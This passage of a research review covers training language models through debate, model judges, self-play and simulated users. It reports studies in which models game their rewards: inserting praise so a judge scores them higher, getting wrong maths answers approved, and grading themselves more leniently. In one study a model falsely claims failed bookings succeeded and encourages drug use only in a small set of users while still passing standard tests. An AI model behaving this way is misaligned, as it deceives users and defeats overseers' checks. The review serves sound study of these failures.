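Debate depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. This fails if a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that nobody finds the error in time, or if the judge prefers a confident falsehood to a careful correction. Training would then reward the more persuasive answer, whether or not it was true, as in any game scored by preferences.

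In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate against itself on questions about short stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech and then a reply. During training, the reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that debater at the end of the debate, regardless of which answer was correct.

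The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after training. This is a more independent check than in the experiments above, because the correct answers came from the people who wrote and checked the reading test, and training never used those answers. The judge had also learned from human verdicts on earlier debates. Before learning from those verdicts, it agreed with a lone advocate 72 per cent of the time, although such advocates were right only half the time.

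For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to persuade the judge without an opponent. The judge did not become more accurate as these models became more persuasive. Showing the judge separate speeches for both answers closed most of the accuracy gap with debate. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing both sides rather than from rebuttal. With these separate speeches, however, accuracy still did not rise as the speakers became more skilled, whereas in debate it did.

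Earlier evidence was mixed. Arnesen and colleagues cite promising results from debates between people and from models with no special training in debate, but also a 2023 attempt to train debaters that did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Their own success came in a setting that favours the honest side, because the judge can see which quotations come from the story. Even so, in one debate between fully trained copies of the model, each copy claimed that the story explicitly stated the answer it was defending, but supported this with a quotation that at most hinted at that answer. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could read the story. In a debate about medicine or physics, the judge might have all the text and still be unable to tell which side had exposed the error.

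## Audits of what the reward teaches

Arnesen and colleagues could tell that debate made their judge more accurate because the reading test came with correct answers that they did not use in training. Researchers can check other rewards in a similar way by recording the reward a model earns, measuring its output independently, and seeing whether the two rise together.

### A hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports such an audit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. In each round of self-play, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the answer key. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key on 1,319 test problems.

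The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share that were correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent.

The accuracy was low by design. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

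$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)f-am$$

The gap can therefore never exceed $1-a$. With an accuracy of about 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and the measured gap was 0.735. In a single run on a related set of problems, where the model could reason in full, accuracy started at 84 per cent and the gap was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers in that run, but there were fewer of them. The restricted setting exaggerates the danger for easy mathematics and is a better guide to tasks that a model usually gets wrong.

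To test whether the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the answer key. The gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Training this short evidently could not raise accuracy much under any reward, so the rising pass rate is more informative than the flat accuracy.

After training, judges that had played no part in it also accepted more of the model's wrong answers. The share that Gemma-3-12B accepted rose from 76 to 92 per cent, and the share that Llama-3.1-8B accepted rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Zhou then trained the model against Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges together, rewarding only answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more of them.

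When Gemma-3-12B was both the model in training and the judge, the pass rate rose without a rise in accuracy in three of five runs. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain did little. The judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems, compared with 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer first. It could see the model's answer in both cases.

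If a judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the one it is checking, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7 per cent here. The actual false acceptance rate was 72 per cent, so the judge's "recomputed" answers must have been influenced by the answers it was checking.

The remedy also worked during training. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This made the score trustworthy, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

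Whether it helps to have a judge solve a problem before grading other solutions depends on whether the judge can solve it correctly. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge pick from 16 candidate programs, then compared its approval of the chosen programs with how many passed hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong.

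Having the judge write its own answer first also works only when answers can be matched. Two good replies to a grieving friend may not share a sentence, so the judge's own reply gives it no definite standard for comparison. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to criteria instead, but did not test this.

### Length, formatting and tone

To see whether written criteria help with open-ended answers, Yu and colleagues ran their 150 bias-prone comparisons both with and without them. Averaged over the nine models, with 50 comparisons for each feature, the results were:

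| Feature that might mislead the judge | Correct choices without criteria | Correct choices with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

Formatting led the judges towards the worse answer, since they were right less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in only 28 per cent of the formatting comparisons without criteria and 74 per cent with them. The best judge with criteria, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 84 per cent over the three features on this deliberately difficult set. Two models built specifically to supply rewards reached only 65 per cent.

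Criteria can also be written as a checklist, with a separate verdict on each item. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions that a program can check, such as using exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. When GPT-OSS-120B judged whole responses, it approved only 55 per cent of those that met every requirement. When it judged one requirement at a time, it recognised 86 per cent of the requirements that had been met. It caught about 71 per cent of failures with either method. The checklist therefore made the judge reject less good work but did little to stop it approving bad work, which is the error that a model gaming its reward exploits.

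In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict how software responds to an agent, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A judge scored the predictions on five criteria. The model learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team then combined the judge's score with exact checks by a program in a ratio of nine to one, and told the judge to give no credit for praise where an exact match was possible.

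The team also tried rewarding predictions that the judge rated as plausible output from a real system. This barely worked, because the judge often rejected predictions that were almost identical to the real output.

### A model that grades itself

A fixed judge has fixed errors, and a model can raise its score only by changing what it writes. If the model in training is also its own judge, it can instead raise its score by becoming more lenient. Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and, given a different prompt, approves it with probability $\rho_\theta(x,y)$. The direction that raises the average reward has two parts:

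$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first part makes approved responses more likely, and the second makes the network approve more of what it already writes. Both raise the reward, and the training procedure doesn't favor better responses over easier grading. Once the network approves everything, all responses earn the same reward, the first part averages to zero, and no training signal remains.

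Dash and colleagues observed this drift in Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that graded its own responses against checklists. Its score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps. They also point to a second cause, which is that the model tends to be overconfident about the mistakes it makes most easily because the same network writes and grades the responses.

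They then added three safeguards:

- The model also trained as a judge, on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent responses.
- It voted up to eight times on each checklist item.
- It lost reward for approving items in responses that had failed overall.

With all three safeguards, the IFEval score rose to 77.0 after 100 steps. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as an outside judge raised it to 84.0 after 200 steps. When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, it could not become more lenient, but the score was 73.8, no better than before training. A judge therefore has to notice errors that the model misses, as well as avoid becoming more lenient. The examples with known verdicts gave the safeguarded version some outside help in noticing these errors.

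### Problems that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can let a model invent its own problems and still have something other than the model check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes programming problems and also solves them:

1. As the proposer, the model reads some earlier problems and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. The system runs the program. It keeps the problem only if the program works, is safe and always gives the same output.
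3. As the solver, the model predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or reconstructs a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.
4. The system checks the answer by running code, and training updates the model in both roles.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, and gives it the list 1, 2, 3. Running the program produces 6, 4, 2, so the system has a correct answer that neither a person nor the model had to supply.

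This loop has two safeguards, screening problems in step 2 and checking answers in step 4. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed them separately in *Survive or Collapse*. In their version, the solver's only task is to predict a program's output. It is rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. The proposer gets more reward when the solver fails, with failure judged against either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed. They used Python and a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output.

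| Problems screened | Answer used to reward the proposer | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Yes | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| Yes | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| No | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| No | Proposer's claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
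| No | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| No | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With screening, the solver learned even when its reward was only for agreeing with itself. Without screening, every Python run collapsed.

The collapse had two causes. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, and it did so within about 200 steps. A solver rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, which left no stable answer to learn. The artificial language can't produce such programs, and the solver rewarded for matching the real output stayed near its starting level there.

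Pu and colleagues also found that a proposer with access to real outputs made the Python solver collapse faster when the solver was rewarded for agreement. They suggest that the proposer's clean, well-formed problems made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. In the artificial language, however, the run with that proposer ended with higher accuracy than the other run, 38 per cent compared with 18.

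Screening had to be strict. When 5 per cent of the rejected problems got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. However, its accuracy on separate test problems held up until a much larger share got through.

Pu and colleagues conclude that screening matters more than the design of the reward. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tried, but all of those rewards are highest for problems the solver never gets right, which encourages the proposer to write unpredictable programs. A reward that gave nothing for unsolvable problems might depend less on screening. Screening also can't make up for a bad judge. GSM8K contains only well-posed problems with one correct answer, and Zhou's model still learned to get wrong answers approved.

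### Formal verification

The strongest check on an answer is a mathematical proof that it is correct. Testing a sorting program on a few lists shows only that it sorts those lists. In formal verification, a specification defines exactly what a program must do, and a verifier accepts the program only with a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input.

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) built self-play on this check, using a verifier for the programming language Rust. A proposer received earlier specifications marked as easy, medium, hard or impossible for the current solver, and wrote new ones of a requested difficulty. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, attempted each new specification ten times and trained only on solutions that passed. The researchers did not penalise rejected solutions, because the verifier sometimes fails to prove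 a correct program.

All three methods below started from the same collection of specifications, Dafny2Verus. These runs used the problems in two other collections, MBPP and HumanEval, only for testing.

| Success on the first attempt | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions to the original problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without verified solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
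| Self-play with verified solutions | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Removing verification cut the success rate roughly in half. Judging by these figures, inventing thousands of extra problems did not help without a reliable check on the solutions.

Even a proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If a sorting specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the original numbers, a program that returns an empty list passes.

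Conversation has no equivalent of the specification or the proof. Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a reply comforting or an explanation clear, and whether either works depends on the listener. Nor can anyone run a proposed conversation twice to confirm that it has one definite right outcome. A program can check parts of a conversation, such as whether an assistant booked the flight it claims to have booked, but a developer who rewards only those parts leaves the rest unchecked.

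### Approval from simulated users

A common substitute for checking a reply is to ask users whether they liked it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful replies. A copy of the original model simulated the users' thumbs up or thumbs down in every setting except one, which used GPT-4o-mini. They trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

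The researchers chose four situations in which a harmful reply might please a user. In one, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.

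Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because the tests contained nothing that would trigger the behaviour.

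The safeguards worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety training, up to 75 per cent of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it steered users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. (The hidden-role players that He and colleagues trained similarly told fewer outright lies and concealed more.)

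The obvious objection is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that most people would not respond this way and that one of their four situations is unrealistic, but argue that this matters less given the 2 per cent result. Some real users do want agreement more than good advice, and nobody can accurately rate an error they can't see. The descriptions of susceptible users also often implied that they were gullible, which may have made them too easy to identify, but the researchers report that the result held without that hint.

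The experiment shows what training does with such ratings but does not measure how common they are. It covers only conversations of one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers repeated the main result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters but did not test real users, citing cost and ethics. They point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

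### Competing for a simulated audience

In the experiments with approval, the researchers built in a reward for harmful replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead looked for deception when models were rewarded only for being more popular than a rival. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini voted between them as 20 people with different backgrounds. Training taught the model to imitate the winner and, in the version shown below, also to predict the voters' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

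In direct comparisons, the simulated audience preferred the trained models to the originals between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages covering 1,024 new items in each area.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
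| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. That is roughly 17 posts before training and 49 after, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Qwen's false product claims rose from about 9 pitches to 13, which could easily be chance.

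Deception and popularity also didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less honest with almost no gain in sales.

El and Zou cite research warning that simulated people may not behave like real ones, and they tested one of their results with human participants. People who compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training chose the later one in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more appealing to real people, but the test did not separate honest pitches from misleading ones, so we can't tell from it whether the false claims helped persuade anyone.

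## Studies of simulated users, checked with real people

Someone asking a chatbot for help with a job application may explain the request badly, change it halfway through or give up, and a user simulator has to do the same. A copy of the chatbot is a poor simulator because its training has made it patient, clear and helpful.

### How to build a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is to give an assistant model a goal and tell it to act like a person. For CollabLLM, a training method described below, Shirley Wu and colleagues instructed the model playing the user to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. Prompting needs no human data, but the resulting messages tend to be orderly and cooperative.

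Another method is to train a model on the human side of real conversations. The model learns to predict the person's next message $u_{t+1}$ from the conversation so far, $c_t$, and a short summary of what the person wanted, $I$. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log P_\theta(u_{t+1}\mid I,c_t)\Big]$$

Many researchers use WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. In one conversation, a user wanted to turn a website into a PDF. The chatbot listed the steps, and the user replied, "Can you do that for me?" The chatbot explained that it couldn't, and the user left. The training data marks where conversations like this end, so the simulator also learns when people stop.

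Recorded messages don't show what users thought of the replies they received. So in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. They report that using these ratings instead of a separate judge model to train the assistant cuts computation by more than half without making the assistant worse. But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred the assessments in the simulators' training data, so the simulators learned its guesses about what users thought.

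Predicting recorded messages also treats one of many plausible replies as the only correct one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from a particular person. A judge model sees that person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply seems more likely to be human) to 7 (the simulated one does), and the reward is

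$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A score of 4, meaning the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this limit because simulators in early experiments learned to seem more human to the judge than the real people did.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from such pairs. In chatbot conversations, people picked the simulated reply 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 49 per cent for a simulator that had only learned to predict messages, and 50 per cent for one rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50, 41 and 52 per cent, in the same order.

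A perfect imitation would fool people half the time, so 57 per cent is slightly too high. The simulator may have learned what people expect a human message to look like, and the reward allows this because a score of 5 earns more than a score of 4. The test also covered single replies rather than conversations. Wang and colleagues did not use the simulator to train an assistant.

### Assistants as substitutes for people

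A simulated user that is too cooperative makes an assistant look better than it is. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MIMESIS* using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require both conversation and the use of software. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with real users, but between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent when leading assistant models played the users. Training with such simulated users would reward many conversations that would have failed with a person.

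Evidence from bargaining suggests that the problem goes beyond writing style. In 2026 Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and the assistant built from it, on how well they predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. Base models outperformed their assistant versions by nearly ten to one. The assistants did better on one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games.

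One explanation is that assistant training teaches a model what people approve of, which differs from what they do after several rounds of disappointing offers. Much like Lewis and colleagues' negotiators, a negotiator trained against a simulated buyer that accepts every reasonable price never learns what to do when a buyer refuses out of annoyance. However, predicting a choice is easier than holding a conversation, and it is hard to keep a base model to a given goal. Training on human messages is one way to make a model behave more like a person while still being able to follow a goal.

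### One assistant trained with different users

A simulator can seem realistic without being useful for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested usefulness directly by training copies of the same assistant with different simulators. The assistant was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and all the main simulators came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

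- The basic role-player followed a prompt and wrote every user message.
- The seeded role-player continued from a real person's first message.
- The role-player with personas also received a random instruction, such as to be impatient.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from the human side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and also continued from a real first message.

Each simulated conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two judge models then scored it from 0 to 10. The judges had access to the simulated user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the messages. The researchers also trained one assistant without a simulator by having it write single replies at different points in real conversations.

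In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants, chose one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons against the original assistant and 57.3 per cent against the assistant trained with the basic role-player. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won only 50.6 per cent against the original, so its training made no detectable difference to people.

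The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Assistant's training | WildBench requirements met | Judges' score with the basic role-player, out of 100 | Judges' score with the fine-tuned simulator, out of 100 | Wins against the original, with people |
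|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Seeded role-player | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 | Not tested |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player fell furthest behind in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points fewer of the WildBench requirements than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The gap was 11.8 points in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, whereas a writer has to adapt to what the user wants. All the tasks in the human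 study involved writing, so the benefit people noticed may not extend to technical work.

In their comments, people often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to the conversation. It lost when they wanted a brief or strictly formatted response, and some found its responses too long or too literary.

The human study doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator was also given real first messages and the basic role-player wasn't. On WildBench, giving the role-player real first messages narrowed its 7.9-point gap with the fine-tuned simulator by 3.0 points. The remaining 4.9 points are better evidence for fine-tuning, but people never compared the assistants trained with these two simulators.

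It is also unclear whether the assistant needed a simulator. An assistant trained on single replies in real conversations did as well on WildBench as one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and neither was significantly better in direct comparisons. But WildBench favours the single-reply method because it also tests one reply to an existing conversation. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. A trial with real people could test whether they notice that advantage.

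Suh and colleagues conclude that larger models make better fine-tuned simulators but not better role-players, though the contrast in their figures is less sharp. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference, while increasing it from 14 to 32 billion produced an assistant that won 56.8 per cent of comparisons with the assistant from the 14-billion simulator. For newer role-playing models with personas, the same increase from 14 to 32 billion gave a win rate of 53.3 per cent. This gain is small, but its margin of error of 2.7 points also excludes 50 per cent.

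The researchers trained only one assistant for each simulator, so the margins of error account for the choice of test conversations but not for variation between training runs. But when they repeated the main WildBench experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order.

### Results checked only with other simulators

Trials with people are expensive, so researchers often test an assistant with simulators that were not used in its training. The table above shows both the value and the limits of this check. When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with it scored almost as high as the best assistant. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, it scored almost ten points lower than the best assistant, which correctly showed that it was the weaker of the two.

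It still scored 12 points higher than the original assistant with that unfamiliar simulator, even though people saw no difference between the two. One possible reason is that the same two judge models supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly. An unfamiliar simulator can therefore help rank assistants without showing that any of them has improved for people.

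The evidence for agents trained with MIMESIS, a simulator from Meta, is of this weaker kind. Phan and colleagues built the simulator in three stages. They first trained a model with 9 billion parameters to predict human messages, using 21.2 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which rewards difficult behaviour in customer-service conversations.

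The researchers defined 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements once the assistant has made progress, or ignoring a request for clarification. For each conversation, a judge model scores how clearly the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at a suitable point ($p$), how natural it seems ($n$) and whether it fits the facts of the case ($c$). The reward is

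$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}$$

The simulator receives half the reward if it announces the behaviour instead of showing it. It did something like this in 41 per cent of its first attempts, for example by writing that it would now act as a frustrated customer. A third of the examples call for no difficult behaviour, so that the simulator doesn't become uncooperative with everyone.

Phan and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent, one with users simulated by MIMESIS, a small model built for that purpose, and the other with users simulated by GPT-5.5, a leading general-purpose model. They then tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 points compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

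Most of the improvement came from practising with a simulated user at all, and the choice of simulated user made a smaller difference. For example, with Ditto-8B, one of the nine test users, the untrained agent scored 19.5, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 27.6 and the one trained with MIMESIS scored 29.8.

The researchers also gave the agent more detailed feedback. After each reply, a coach model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the reply could have been better. Training reinforced the words in the agent's reply that became more likely when a copy of the agent was given the note. This raised the average score to 31.1.

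All nine test users were simulated, and two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are poor substitutes for real users on τ-bench. Of the simulators tested on τ-bench, MIMESIS came closest to matching human success rates, which is a reason to expect some benefit for people. But in another test, a judge model could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89 per cent of the time.

### Reducing the mismatch with real users

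Training can reduce the differences between a simulator and real people. Phan and colleagues found that MIMESIS scored 80.2 out of 100 for overall similarity to human users on τ-bench, compared with 73.9 for a version not trained in difficult behaviour. The score covers how users communicate, disclose information, clarify requests and react to errors, as well as how often the agent succeeds. However, GPT-5.6 identified the difficult behaviours in the original conversations and GPT-5.5 judged whether the simulator showed them, so the training partly reflects language models' judgements of what is realistic.

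A simulator can also become less realistic while the assistant is learning. The fine-tuned simulator in Suh and colleagues' study learned from people's responses to older versions of ChatGPT. As the assistant changes, it may write replies unlike any that those people saw, and the simulator has no examples of how people respond to them. The assistant could then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as the adversary exploited KataGo's.

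Suh and colleagues propose two remedies but did not test either. One is to start each simulation partway through a real conversation and continue for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant that practises for only one or two turns may never learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation. The other is to have people talk to the updated assistant at intervals and retrain the simulator on those conversations, which requires some of the human effort that simulation was meant to avoid.

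### CollabLLM

CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards an assistant for the later effects of its replies. For each possible reply, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue and scores the reply by the average quality of those conversations. Quality includes the final result, how much the user had to read and write, and how interactive the assistant was. Suppose a user asks for a blog post without naming the audience. If the assistant asks who will read it, the user gets no text immediately but may avoid two rounds of corrections, so the question can receive a higher score than a quick draft.

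In a trial with 201 people, the trained assistant increased user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. This seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' result, because both studies used a role-playing simulator and Suh and colleagues took their basic prompt from CollabLLM.

CollabLLM also differed by training a larger assistant, with 8 billion parameters, and by including the user's effort in its reward, whereas Suh and colleagues' reward came entirely from judge models' scores. A role-playing simulator may therefore be good enough when the reward measures something people care about. Neither study varied the reward and the simulator separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

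### AMIE

Medical conversations are private and hard to collect, which makes simulated patients attractive. Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses, trained partly on simulated consultations. One model played a patient with a given condition, and AMIE played the doctor. A critic model commented on the consultation, and AMIE tried again using the comments. The improved consultations became training examples for the next version. AMIE also trained on real medical conversations and examination questions.

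Tao Tu and colleagues tested AMIE in a randomised study published in 2025. Actors played patients in 159 cases and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. But the format put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they rarely meet new patients through text chat. The actors also followed prepared cases, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it.

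In 2026 Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported a study in which 100 real patients at an academic medical centre talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Reviewers who did not know which diagnoses and treatment plans came from AMIE and which came from doctors found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

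The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. It also didn't test a version of AMIE trained without simulated patients, so it is better evidence about the whole system than about the effect of that training.

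## How skill is measured when there is no final score

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly track progress by having programs play or talk with one another. A model's win rate against its own copy is the easiest number to collect, but it reveals almost nothing about skill. If the copies take each seat equally often and a draw counts as half a win, each should win half the time, however well or badly they play. The win rate against a slightly older copy is not much more informative. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues' model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, both at the start of training and near the end.

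### Other opponents

Scores against a fixed opponent can be compared over time, but they may not predict performance against other opponents, as Lewis and colleagues found when they tested their negotiation models with people. Testing an agent against many of its past versions reveals when it has forgotten how to beat earlier ones, as it did for AlphaStar, but those versions all come from the same training run and may play in similar ways.

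Cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, exposes such habits. In a cooperative game, a researcher trains $k$ agents with the same method but different random seeds and computes

$$\text{cross-play score}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the team's average reward when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $j$ the second. The self-play score is the average of $J(\pi_i,\pi_i)$. In the game with ten levers, self-play agents score 1 with their own copies and about 0.11 in cross-play, and the difference is the cost of their private conventions. A high cross-play score is still no guarantee of success with strangers. Language models that start from the same base model may share a convention that other models and people don't know.

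An opponent trained to exploit the learner, like the one trained against KataGo, can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. People are the most relevant partners for a conversational system, but studies with people are often small. Ye and colleagues' Werewolf model, for example, played only 20 games against human teams.

The cross-play formula doesn't help in a zero-sum game because the two sides' rewards cancel out. Researchers instead get a table of who beats whom and need a way to turn it into a ranking.

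### Elo ratings, cycles and copies

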